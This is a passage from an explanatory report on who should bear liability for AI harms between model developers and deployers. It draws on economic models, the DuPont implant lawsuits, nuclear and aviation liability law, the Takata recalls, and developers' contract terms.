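Finally, one developer may serve many small deployers. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies use the model, and the testing would cost the developer $25,000 and save each pharmacy $40. The pharmacies would save $40,000 in total, so the testing is worthwhile. But no pharmacy would pay for it alone, and each could hope to benefit from testing that the others paid for. Calabresi and Melamed count the cost of excluding such "freeloaders" among the costs of bargaining.

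These obstacles make the legal rule important. Shavell assumes that companies rely on the rule because a separate agreement costs too much to negotiate and record. A large developer and a large bank might correct a bad rule by contract, but the developer probably couldn't do the same with a thousand small pharmacies.

### Price and the amount of use

Even careful companies cause some accidents, and the number depends on how much people use the product. In Shavell's example, taxi drivers who are liable only for carelessness pay nothing for the pedestrians they hit while driving carefully. Fares are then too low, people take too many taxis, and more pedestrians are hurt. If drivers are liable for every accident they cause, fares rise to cover the injuries and people take fewer rides.

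If the testing costs 25, precautions and remaining accidents cost 71 a year in total. Suppose the assistant is worth 60 a year to the pharmacy before those costs. The pharmacy should not launch it, and won't if the two companies together bear all the losses. Under the first rule, the developer adds 25 to its price and the pharmacy bears another 46. Under the second, those figures are 55 and 16. The pharmacy's total cost is 71 either way. Under ordinary negligence, however, customers bear the remaining loss of 30, so the pharmacy pays only 41 and launches an assistant that costs society 11 more than it is worth.

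The two rules have different effects if the developer cannot adjust its price to each customer's risk. Suppose it also supplies a greeting-card company that uses the model to write birthday poems, which cause no injuries. If the developer bears the remaining losses and charges everyone the same, it may add 15 to each customer's price instead of adding 30 to the pharmacy's and nothing to the card company's. The pharmacy's bill falls to 56, so it launches the assistant, while the card company may give up a harmless product.

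Shavell describes a similar problem with power lawn mowers. If the manufacturer pays for all injuries to careful users, the price of a mower can include the average cost of those injuries, but the owner has no reason to mow less often. This is an argument for leaving the remaining loss with the deployer, which decides what the product does and how many people use it. But the number of accidents also depends on how widely the developer sells its model, and a developer that bears none of the remaining loss has less reason to consider those accidents.

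Shavell proved that when the two sides cannot bargain, no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each would need to bear the whole loss, which is impossible for the same reason that no fixed split worked. A tax on one side's activity could solve this problem. For example, the deployer could bear the remaining losses while the developer paid a charge for each use of its model. But the charge would have to reflect the risk of each kind of use, and a regulator may know no more about that risk than the developer does.

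## What do economic models of the AI supply chain predict?

In the pharmacy calculations, each company could only take or skip a single precaution, but in two recent economic models of AI supply chains, each company chooses how much to spend on safety. The developer chooses first because it trains the model before anyone builds on it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak safety rule that applies only to the deployer can make the product less safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds no such effect in a market with several competing deployers, and also works out what happens when the law moves liability from the deployers to the developer.

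### How a safety rule can lower safety

The model by Laufer and colleagues has one developer and one deployer, and events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one company or both.
2. The developer raises the product's safety from zero to a level it chooses, or walks away.
3. The deployer raises safety further, or walks away.
4. The product earns revenue, and the companies split it in agreed proportions. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

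In the simplest version, safety is all that the companies choose, and a safer product earns more. Let *d* be the safety level when the developer finishes and *f* the final level. If every cost and revenue parameter is 1 and the companies share revenue equally, their profits are:

- Developer: *f*/2 − *d*²
- Deployer: *f*/2 − (*f* − *d*)²

In the general version, each company has its own cost parameter and the revenue split can vary. Cost rises with the square of the improvement, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much.

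Without a floor, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level the developer reached, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, so final safety is 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 on safety and keeps 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it reached without the requirement. If the developer invests nothing, the deployer must supply the whole 0.49. That costs the deployer 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The developer also receives 0.245 and has spent nothing, so it makes more than the 0.1875 it made before. It therefore stops investing, and final safety drops to 0.49. Without the requirement, a developer that invested nothing would have received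 only 0.125, because the deployer would have stopped at 0.25.

In Fast Company Middle East's article about the work, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the developer to a food supplier. If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on suppliers, the suppliers have a reason to relax their own quality controls.

The same formulas give drops larger than 0.01 at other floors. Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the developer to stop investing, and a floor just above 0.375 cuts final safety by a quarter. Floors above 0.5 raise safety. A floor can still lower safety if the companies can renegotiate the revenue split once they know the floor. With a floor of 0.49, Laufer and colleagues calculate that the developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, but final safety is still 0.49.

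Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety floor on the deployer lowers safety for every revenue split that gives both companies a share. In a revised version, they let the companies choose the product's performance as well as its safety. Under their cost formulas, they prove the same result whenever both companies would have invested in both qualities without regulation. In one example, a developer supplies deployers in three industries, and a single floor for all three makes every product less safe.

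The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published the work in July 2026, and the news site Gizmodo covered it under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026). The headline is broader than the finding, since a floor on the developer alone never lowers safety in this model.

The finding also depends on safer products earning more. If customers cannot tell a safe assistant from a dangerous one, the companies may invest nothing in safety unless a rule requires it. A weak minimum standard then cannot make the product less safe, because there is no voluntary investment for it to reduce.

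### Floors for both companies

The same formulas show what happens under stricter floors and under floors for the developer:

| Floor | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the deployer | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
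| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 and 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not achieve this with a simple promise, because once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the deployer would earn 0.31 by stopping at 0.75 but only 0.25 by continuing to 1. The developer would expect this and would not invest the extra amount. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device, which lets each company rely on the other to do its part. They suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

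A strict floor on the deployer alone also brings safety to 1 in this example. The developer then invests just enough to keep the deployer from leaving and takes all the profit. So the case for regulating both companies here depends less on the final level of safety than on what it costs to reach and who pays. Because the deployer makes no profit, any increase in its costs would drive it out of the market.

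### Floors and damages

A safety floor is a regulation rather than a liability rule, because it applies whether or not anyone is hurt. This model includes no accidents, injured people or damages. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model does not show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes.

Damages can instead raise final safety without reducing the developer's investment. Suppose the deployer has no floor to meet, but expects to pay 0.1 in damages for each unit by which final safety falls short of 1. Under the formulas above, the deployer adds 0.30 instead of 0.25, again regardless of what the developer did. The developer has no new reason to cut back, so it still invests 0.25 and final safety rises to 0.55.

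The weak floor lowered safety because it made the deployer replace whatever the developer withdrew. A liability rule could have a similar effect if the deployer owed full damages for a product below some standard and nothing for a product above it. Negligence and defect rules work roughly this way, so a low standard that courts applied only to deployers might create the same risk. Laufer and colleagues did not study that case.

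### Several deployers and a negotiated fee

Tsoy models one developer that sells access to several competing companies. The example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. In the basic version the agencies bear all the costs of such accidents, including any penalties, and the developer bears none. There are four stages:

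1. The developer chooses how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee for access.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *k* is the agency's safety data and *n* is the developer's. The term *a* covers production and the accidents that training cannot prevent, and *b* covers the accident costs that training can reduce. A higher β means that accident costs fall faster as data accumulates. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data is less relevant to the agency's work. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth about 100 of the agency's own.

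The developer has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose extra training would cost the developer 60 and save ten agencies 10 each, or 100 in total. If the developer can capture only half of that through higher fees, it gets 50 and skips the training. It cannot insist on recovering its costs, because it negotiates after it has spent the money. Holmstrom described this free-riding problem. The problem is worse when the developer charges per use than when it charges a flat subscription, because a per-use charge also discourages sales.

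The developer's underinvestment does not always make the agencies' products less safe. Each agency adds data until another example would cost more than it saves, which gives it a target for the total. If the target is 100, each agency adds 40 when the developer's data is worth 60, and 70 when it is worth only 30. In the second case, ten agencies pay separately for work that the developer could have done once. The products are less safe only if the developer should have gone beyond the agencies' target, which is more likely when it has many customers.

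The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with lower accident costs takes business from its rivals. Tsoy's main comparisons leave out any harm to customers that the companies do not pay for, so they do not show that the agencies spend too much from the public's point of view. In an appendix, Tsoy adds that harm and finds that it does not always justify more spending on safety. Safer AI lowers the agencies' costs, so they sell more. Because some accidents happen however well the companies train the model, the extra sales can cause extra harm, as extra trips do in Shavell's taxi example.

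Tsoy also considers rival developers and openly released models. If an agency can threaten to switch, it pays a lower fee, but the companies don't change how much they invest in safety. This is because the threat reduces what the developer earns from every agency without changing how much more it can earn by making its model safer.

### Why weak floors do no harm in Tsoy's model

In the example with a target of 100, a floor of 90 on the agencies' products changes nothing. A floor of 120 makes the agencies add data until their products reach 120. The developer does not reduce its own investment in either case.

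The two economic models differ in how deployers respond to a less safe AI model. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a deployer without a floor adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a floor gives the developer a new opportunity to leave work to the deployer. In Tsoy's model, agencies already make up any shortfall up to their target because each extra example costs them the same amount, so a weak floor gives the developer no new opportunity.

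The effect of bargaining also depends on when it happens. Laufer and colleagues found that bargaining over the revenue split would not prevent the drop in safety. But in their analysis, the companies agree on the split before either of them invests, so a developer that cuts back afterwards keeps its share. In Tsoy's, the agencies negotiate after the developer has trained the model, and they pay less for a model that needs more work.

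Both models are purely theoretical, so they cannot establish which response is more common. A developer usually finishes a model before most of its customers sign up, which fits Tsoy's order of events better. But both economic models assume that deployers can see how safe the developer's model is. A pharmacy that cannot see this would not know how much safety to add or how much less to pay. Both also assume that a deployer can only make a model safer, although experiments show that fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards.

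In all the models, a minimum safety standard for the developer alone does not reduce the safety of the final product, as long as the standard is not so strict that companies leave the market. Also in all of them, a strict enough standard for deployers raises the safety of the products that remain on sale.

### Moving liability to the developer

In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the developer pay for some accidents. Suppose an agency expects accident costs of 100 a year and pays the developer a fee of 300. If the law makes the developer bear 60 of the 100, the fee rises to 360. The agency still pays 400 in total, and the developer still keeps 300 after paying for accidents. Both companies also invest as much in safety as before. Dividing the same liability differently changes only the fee, much as the legal rule did not affect the size of the herd in Coase's example because the parties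 could bargain.

The result is different if the law creates new liability, for example by letting customers recover losses they used to bear themselves. The companies then save more by preventing accidents, which encourages investment. But they also pay for accidents that training cannot prevent, which makes the product less profitable. They sell less of it, so a given improvement in safety prevents fewer accidents and saves less money.

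In Tsoy's formulas, the incentive to invest depends on the product of the accident costs that training can reduce and the margin left after the costs that training cannot reduce. If new liability raises the reducible costs by 20% and cuts the margin by 10%, the product rises by 8%. If it raises those costs by only 5%, with the same cut in margin, the product falls by about 5.5%. New liability is therefore most likely to increase investment when it covers accidents that the companies can prevent.

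The finding that dividing liability differently changes only the fee depends on what the companies negotiate. In the basic model, the developer and an agency agree on the fee, and the agency then chooses its safety effort. In the liability extension, they negotiate the fee and the agency's safety effort together. Tsoy makes this change because a developer that pays for accidents will want the agency to do a minimum amount of safety work.

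In the pharmacy example, a pharmacy that bears all the losses will run its $16,000 check because it prevents $30,000 in expected losses. If the law moves 60% of the losses to the developer after the two companies have fixed the fee, the check saves the pharmacy only $12,000, so the pharmacy drops it unless the contract requires it.

Tsoy's formulas lead to the same conclusion. If β is 1 and an agency chooses its effort after fixing the fee, bearing only 40% of the reducible accident costs lowers its target for safety data to about 63% of the original level. The developer may invest more because it now bears the other 60%, but that may not exactly make up the difference. The division of liability therefore matters most when the contract does not cover the deployer's safety work.

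The finding also requires that both companies can pay damages. Neither model covers insolvency or catastrophic harm, and Tsoy limits the analysis to smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Suppose an overdose costs $1 million and the pharmacy has only $100,000. Its check lowers the chance of an overdose by 3 percentage points, which saves the pharmacy at most $3,000 a year, so the pharmacy will not spend $16,000 on it even if it alone is liable. If the developer were liable instead and could pay the full $1 million, it would gain by paying for the check.

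## What happened when other industries moved liability along the supply chain?

The predictions about developers and deployers so far come from mathematical models, but older industries provide evidence about real companies. In these industries, a wave of lawsuits or a new law suddenly changed who paid for injuries. In the case closest to AI, a supplier stopped supplying even though it had won every trial.

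### Five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but several years later they began to see implants break apart and patients lose bone. The many lawsuits that followed bankrupted Vitek in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek the plastic for the implants, a material with many industrial uses.

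*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits against DuPont, involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

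Fischer thought liability would drive DuPont, the manufacturer of Teflon, out of the medical market. The courts sided with DuPont, but the component rule protected it only from damages, not from the cost of defending itself. In January 1993, DuPont told customers that it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year.

Other suppliers drew the same conclusion, partly because patients with silicone breast implants were suing the companies that had supplied the silicone. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many that stayed demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer could honour them. Suppliers lost very little revenue by leaving, since the implant market brought in about $50 for every $1 million they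 earned from other industries.

### Measuring the missing implants

Galasso and Luo used patents to estimate how many new devices this prevented. They sorted 46,645 American medical-device patents, applied for from 1985 to 1995, into about 2,700 narrow technical categories. A category counted as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents concerned implants. They then compared how patenting changed after 1990 in implant categories and in other categories, such as breathing equipment and surgical instruments. The change in the other categories indicates what would probably have happened to implant patenting without the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could themselves explain a fall in patenting.

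On this comparison, the average implant category should have had about 1.54 patents a year after 1990. It had about 0.98, or 36% fewer. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened afterward as more suppliers left.

Lost supplies were probably an important cause of the fall in implant patenting, though perhaps not the only one. To test whether patients wanted fewer implants or implant makers feared being sued themselves, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Patenting by the American companies fell significantly more. Hospital records for 32 procedures also showed no significant drop in demand for implants. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants fell too.

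The lawsuits had no measurable effect on patenting in polymers, even at DuPont. Although the suppliers were sued, implant makers and their patients bore most of the damage. Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, a figure they call illustrative. It does not fully account for the injuries some of those devices would have caused.

### A shield for suppliers

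Congress responded in August 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. According to Medmarc's *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act*, a supplier can be liable for harm from an implant only if it acts as the implant's manufacturer or seller, or delivers material that does not meet the contract's requirements. Walter and Richards's *The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1999) notes that the Act does not cover the silicone gel and envelope in gel-filled breast implants.

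The component rule already provided most of this protection. The Act mainly added a procedure for suppliers to get out of a lawsuit early and cheaply. They invoked it five times in its first 18 years and won each time.

American implant patenting started to recover soon after the Act, and within four or five years it had returned to its old level relative to other devices. It never rose above that level, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo do not claim that the Act caused the recovery. Implant makers had also been finding new materials and offering suppliers stronger indemnities, which may also have contributed.

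Lawsuits against device makers themselves seem to do less lasting damage. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, examined large groups of lawsuits over medical devices. According to a Cato Institute research brief on their work (2024), the device makers introduced about 40% fewer new products in the affected categories while the litigation lasted, typically seven years, and then recovered. Their patenting did not slow, and the litigation appears to have led them to develop safer devices. A device maker has a business to protect and can redesign its product, whereas DuPont had almost no implant business and no court had found anything wrong with its plastic.

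### Nuclear power sends the bill to the operator

Congress limited the nuclear industry's liability through the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, before the industry had many customers. The accepted view at the time was that commercial nuclear power would need liability limits for both electric utilities and reactor suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), which represents companies the Act protects, still argues that suppliers would be extremely reluctant to do nuclear work without it. Private insurance would not cover every nuclear hazard, and a large enough claim could bankrupt a supplier and leave victims uncompensated.

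Compensation for a nuclear accident comes in two layers. The operator of each large reactor buys insurance, which covered $450 million in 2018. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors in the country split the excess equally per reactor, up to a cap. The two layers now total about $16.1 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act*. They also cover anyone else who is legally responsible, so if a victim sues the maker of a faulty valve, the operator's scheme pays.

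Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is solely liable for an accident, without proof of fault. Victims cannot sue a supplier, such as a valve maker. The operator can recover the money only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and dozens of suppliers do not each have to insure against the same accident.

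This can make payment very fast. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Nobody had to wait for a court to decide how much the plant's staff and a valve that had stuck open had each contributed to the accident.

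Critics object that the scheme protects companies even when they are negligent, and that a large accident would exhaust the fund, as EBSCO notes. A valve maker that saves $1 million by skipping tests will not have to compensate anyone hurt as a result. The operator can test the valve, much as Cardozo expected Buick to test its wheels, or insist on a right of recourse. But sharing the second layer also weakens the operator's own incentive to prevent accidents. If 100 reactors share it, the one that had the accident pays one cent of each extra dollar, though it may also lose a very expensive power station.

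Congress restored some of the suppliers' incentive to be careful in 1988 by creating civil penalties for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers covered by the Department of Energy's indemnity. It is hard to tell whether suppliers shielded from liability have been less careful, because regulators watch nuclear parts closely and serious accidents are rare.

### Did lawsuits make cars and small planes safer?

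Shielding suppliers from liability reduces safety only slightly if liability was preventing few accidents. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that liability had prevented many accidents, at least for widely sold products.

Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The fatal accident rate had been falling for decades, but it fell more slowly once courts applied strict liability. Liability may even have made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, calculate that its rising cost cut sales of new small planes by 90%, so people kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. The estimate depends on lawsuits having caused the collapse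 in sales, which critics of the industry's account dispute.

For cars, John Graham found no effect of liability on road deaths in a regression covering 1950 to 1988. Graham also studied five safety problems in detail, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, which could explode in a crash. Ford changed the tank after bad publicity and a federal investigation that led to stricter standards. Liability wasn't necessary for the improvement in any of the five cases, though in some it may have been enough on its own or sped up the change. There is clearer evidence for the effect of regulation. One study of crash data from 1975 to 1978 credited new car safety rules with saving as many as 9,200 lives.

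These studies cannot completely separate the three pressures, because a lawsuit can create publicity that damages a company's reputation or alerts a regulator. Most of them also compare national trends over decades in which much else changed, so they would miss a modest effect. The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticised the review, and the reply, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, defended it.

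Polinsky and Shavell themselves expect liability to matter more where buyers and regulators miss a danger. Their example is a shield that stops a lawnmower from throwing stones. Customers who do not understand its value will not pay for it, and a regulator may not think to require it. A model that gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 is closer to that lawnmower than to a small plane, whose buyer has strong reason to study its safety record.

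Liability can also affect how much companies spend on developing products. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared manufacturers with different liability costs. At the average level, those costs raised spending on research and development, relative to sales, by 15%, but at very high levels they reduced it. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, cautions that cause and effect are difficult to separate because industries with fast-changing technology also have higher liability costs, so innovation may be causing the lawsuits. Spending more on research also doesn't necessarily make a company's products safer.

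### What pilots did when they could no longer sue

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 provides a cleaner test, but of how liability affects the customer's care rather than the manufacturer's. It ended most claims against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. According to AVweb's *GARA*, claims survive if the manufacturer hid information from the regulator, if the injured person was not on board, or if a written warranty applies. Lawsuits against typical manufacturers fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

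Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff to study how owners and pilots respond to losing the right to sue. When a plane turns 18, its owner can no longer sue the manufacturer, but the manufacturer settled the design long before. Any change in accidents beyond what the plane's age explains must therefore come from how owners and pilots behave. Using registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003, they found that planes past the cutoff had fewer accidents. Owners flew them less, and less often at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

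The published version of the study found that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, as Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Much of that drop came from changes in how much and when people flew, so the figure does not measure how much safer each hour of flying became.

This supports the idea that a deployer will take more care when it cannot pass losses back to the developer. However, pilots who skip precautions risk their own lives, whereas a careless pharmacy mainly endangers its customers and will take more care only if it expects to have to compensate them. The Act also ended the manufacturer's liability when a plane was so old that the manufacturer could do little about its design. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can still fix it, so a similar cutoff would remove a useful incentive to do so.

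### Why a model developer is not DuPont

Galasso and Luo say their result could also occur in AI. Like DuPont, a large model developer sells one general-purpose input to many smaller companies, some of which would go bankrupt after a serious accident. Injured people would then have the same reason to sue the supplier, because it would have the money to pay damages.

Model developers would lose more by leaving, because they earn much of their income from businesses that build on their models. They are therefore unlikely to stop supplying these businesses altogether, but they could still abandon the riskiest customers. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year from businesses, including $5 million from pharmacies, and expects pharmacies to cost it $8 million a year in claims and legal fees. It could charge pharmacies more, as a supplier does in Galasso and Luo's theory when the risk is moderate.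 If pharmacies would not pay enough to cover those costs, it could forbid medical uses and lose only 0.5% of its revenue from businesses.

A company that publishes its model's weights for free is in a position closer to DuPont's. It earns nothing from a pharmacy that downloads the weights, so it can't raise its price to cover liability, and even a small expected legal bill is a reason to stop publishing.

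The lawsuits against DuPont also had little chance of making anyone safer, because its material was not shown to be defective. By contrast, if a model confuses units, the developer can correct it, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to. The fall in implant patents is therefore a strong argument against making developers defend long lawsuits over sound models, but a much weaker one against making them pay for faulty ones. The 1998 Act made a similar distinction by leaving suppliers liable for material that did not meet the contract's requirements. A judge can compare a batch of plastic with its specification early in a case, but this would be much harder for a model, which has no full specification.

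The nuclear arrangement depends on having few licensed operators, all of which must carry insurance. AI deployers are far more numerous, and many are small. If the law sent every claim to them and shielded developers, it would also have to make insurance compulsory, or some patients would collect nothing. Sending every claim to developers instead would give injured people a few wealthy companies to claim against, but a pharmacy that switched off its own safety check would then escape liability, as the careless valve maker does.

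## Who finally pays once contracts, insurance and bankruptcy are counted?

In the pharmacy example, the developer was 60% responsible for the $1 million loss but paid only 5% of it, because its contract capped its liability at $50,000. Contracts, insurance and the companies' assets can affect what each company finally pays more than the court's percentages do. Car makers and their suppliers have divided losses like this for decades, and one supplier's collapse showed where their arrangements fail.

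### How the car industry splits a repair bill

An American car maker must repair a safety defect free of charge, even if a supplier made the faulty part. It then tries to recover the cost under its supply contract, which commonly includes several protections:

- The supplier gives an indemnity against injury claims, and often against the cost of a recall.
- A formula divides the cost of repairs under warranty. The companies might examine 100 returned pumps, find that 70 failed because of the supplier's work, and charge the supplier 70% of the whole bill.
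- The car maker may audit the supplier's factory and test records.
- The supplier must carry insurance, so that it has money to honour the indemnity.

Suppose a recall costs $30 million and the formula assigns $21 million to the supplier. If the supplier's insurance and assets come to $10 million, the car maker bears the other $20 million, whatever the contract provides.

Law firms recommend similar terms for AI in cars. Morgan Lewis' *AI, Supply Chains, and Digital Transformation* (2026) advises stronger contractual protection, such as audit rights, where AI affects a vehicle's safety. Dykema's *Artificial Intelligence* adds a duty to share data for reconstructing accidents. In Dykema's survey of the industry, 48% of respondents named liability for AI driving decisions as a top legal concern, down from 78% a year earlier. Dykema thinks this is because companies have accepted that contracts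 and insurance can solve the problem. Some of the fall may instead reflect a longer list of options, since respondents could choose only three concerns and the new survey added data quality, which 44% chose.

### Takata

Takata's air bags inflated with a propellant made from ammonium nitrate, and many had no drying agent. According to Consumer Reports, moisture, heat and age damaged the propellant, so an air bag could inflate too violently even in a minor crash and spray the driver with shrapnel.

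The US recalls covered about 67 million Takata air bags in more than 42 million vehicles. BTW Media (2026) gives the US regulator's count as 28 deaths and at least 400 alleged injuries, and found no reliable worldwide total. Takata filed for bankruptcy in 2017. Some early repairs had replaced old Takata inflators with new ones of the same kind, which car makers later had to recall as well. Dealership Guy reports, using Carfax data, that more than 4.8 million vehicles still had the defective inflators twelve years after the first big recall.

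The usual protections did not work. Audits depend on honest records, and in 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud for giving car makers false test data. It agreed to pay $850 million to the car makers, $125 million to injured people and a $25 million fine. The car makers' share comes to less than $13 for each air bag recalled in the United States, far below the cost of replacing one. The car makers still had to do the repairs, and injured drivers could still sue them. Toyota, BMW, Mazda and Subaru together also agreed to pay $553 million to settle owners' claims for financial losses.

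Takata supplied airbags to much of the car industry, so its customers all needed reimbursement at about the same time. An indemnity that might have been enough for one car maker with one bad batch was not enough for all of them. Customers of a developer whose model runs inside thousands of products could end up in the same position.

### What model developers' contracts provide

Model developers' standard terms protect customers much less than a typical car supply contract does. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit what Anthropic and a customer can owe each other to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, including for negligence and strict product liability. The example's $50,000 cap is therefore realistic for a pharmacy that spends that much on the model each year. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar cap, with exceptions for gross negligence and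 wilful misconduct. OpenAI updated the agreement that December, but the wording of the exceptions was the same in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

Developers that publish their models' weights often use a standard open-source licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025 under the MIT licence, which disclaims all liability.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek R1 |
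|---|---|---|---|
| Most the developer owes a customer | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Nothing |
| Developer's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | None |
| Customer's indemnity | Claims related to its inputs and data, or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its application or content, or to prohibited uses | None |
| Who must check the answers | Customer | Customer | Customer, in practice |

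The liability caps at Anthropic and OpenAI do not apply to their indemnities. If a pharmacy uses one of their models and someone sues it because an answer copied a textbook, the developer may have to cover the whole judgment. The pharmacy has no indemnity if an answer puts someone in hospital and they sue.

The customer's indemnity to OpenAI is much broader. The pharmacy's assistant is a "Customer Application", so if the injured person sues OpenAI, the pharmacy may have to cover the damages and legal fees. A developer that paid the full $1 million could use this clause to claim all of it back from the pharmacy, even though the judge held the developer mostly responsible. Without the clause, it could recover only the pharmacy's 40% share, or $400,000.

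Anthropic's clause is narrower and applies differently to the three overdoses. In version B, the pharmacy supplied the wrong dose, so the claim clearly relates to the pharmacy's data. In version A, the model made the mistake, so the connection is less clear. Anthropic could argue that any claim about an answer "relates to" the question that produced it, but then the clause would cover nearly every lawsuit, and the separate wording about prohibited uses would have little purpose.

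Both companies also make the customer responsible for deciding whether answers are suitable for its use. Anthropic's customers must tell users to check factual statements independently. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, add that users are responsible for what its agents do on their behalf. They also say that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but they include rules for a product called ChatGPT for Healthcare. A court deciding whether medical use was foreseeable would probably give weight to both the disclaimer and the rules for a healthcare product.

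### Which terms a court can set aside

These contracts bind only the companies that agreed to them. The person who took the overdose can sue the developer for the full loss if the law makes the developer liable, and in the EU no contract can reduce that claim. The disclaimers may still affect the case as evidence, since a pharmacy that promised to check answers and did not will look careless.

Courts also limit what companies can agree between themselves. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, does not let a company exempt itself from responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury. American courts often refuse to apply an indemnity to the negligence of the company it protects unless the wording clearly covers it. OpenAI's indemnity does not mention OpenAI's negligence, so the pharmacy would have a reasonable argument against repaying the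 developer's 60%. It would have no similar argument against the cap in Anthropic's terms, which expressly mention negligence.

### A deployer that cannot pay

Even an uncapped indemnity is limited by what the company that gives it can pay. If the pharmacy has $300,000 in assets, a developer that pays the injured customer $1 million can recover at most $300,000.

A shortage of assets also leads the pharmacy to take less care. Its check costs $16,000 and prevents $30,000 in expected losses. But the check saves a pharmacy with $300,000 in assets only $9,000 (3% of $300,000), so the pharmacy will not pay for it. Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A large company can create the problem deliberately by running a risky product through a subsidiary with few assets.

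The customer's loss depends on how the law divides liability. Suppose the developer is 60% responsible and can pay:

- If only the pharmacy is liable, the customer collects 300 and loses 700.
- Under proportionate liability, the customer collects 600 from the developer and 300 from the pharmacy, and loses 100.
- Under joint and several liability, the customer collects everything, and the developer bears the 700 that the pharmacy cannot pay.

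Joint and several liability can also lead the pharmacy to run the check again. Each accident now costs the developer 700, so the check is worth 21 to the developer. If the developer offers the pharmacy a discount of 10 for running it, the pharmacy gains 3 and the developer gains 11. The discount works only if the developer can tell whether the check is on. The pharmacy in version B switched its check off because it was a nuisance, and might do so again after collecting the discount.

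Joint and several liability does not help the customer, however, if the developer is not liable. If a court finds the pharmacy solely at fault in version B, the customer collects 300 and bears the rest of the loss.

### What recourse is worth

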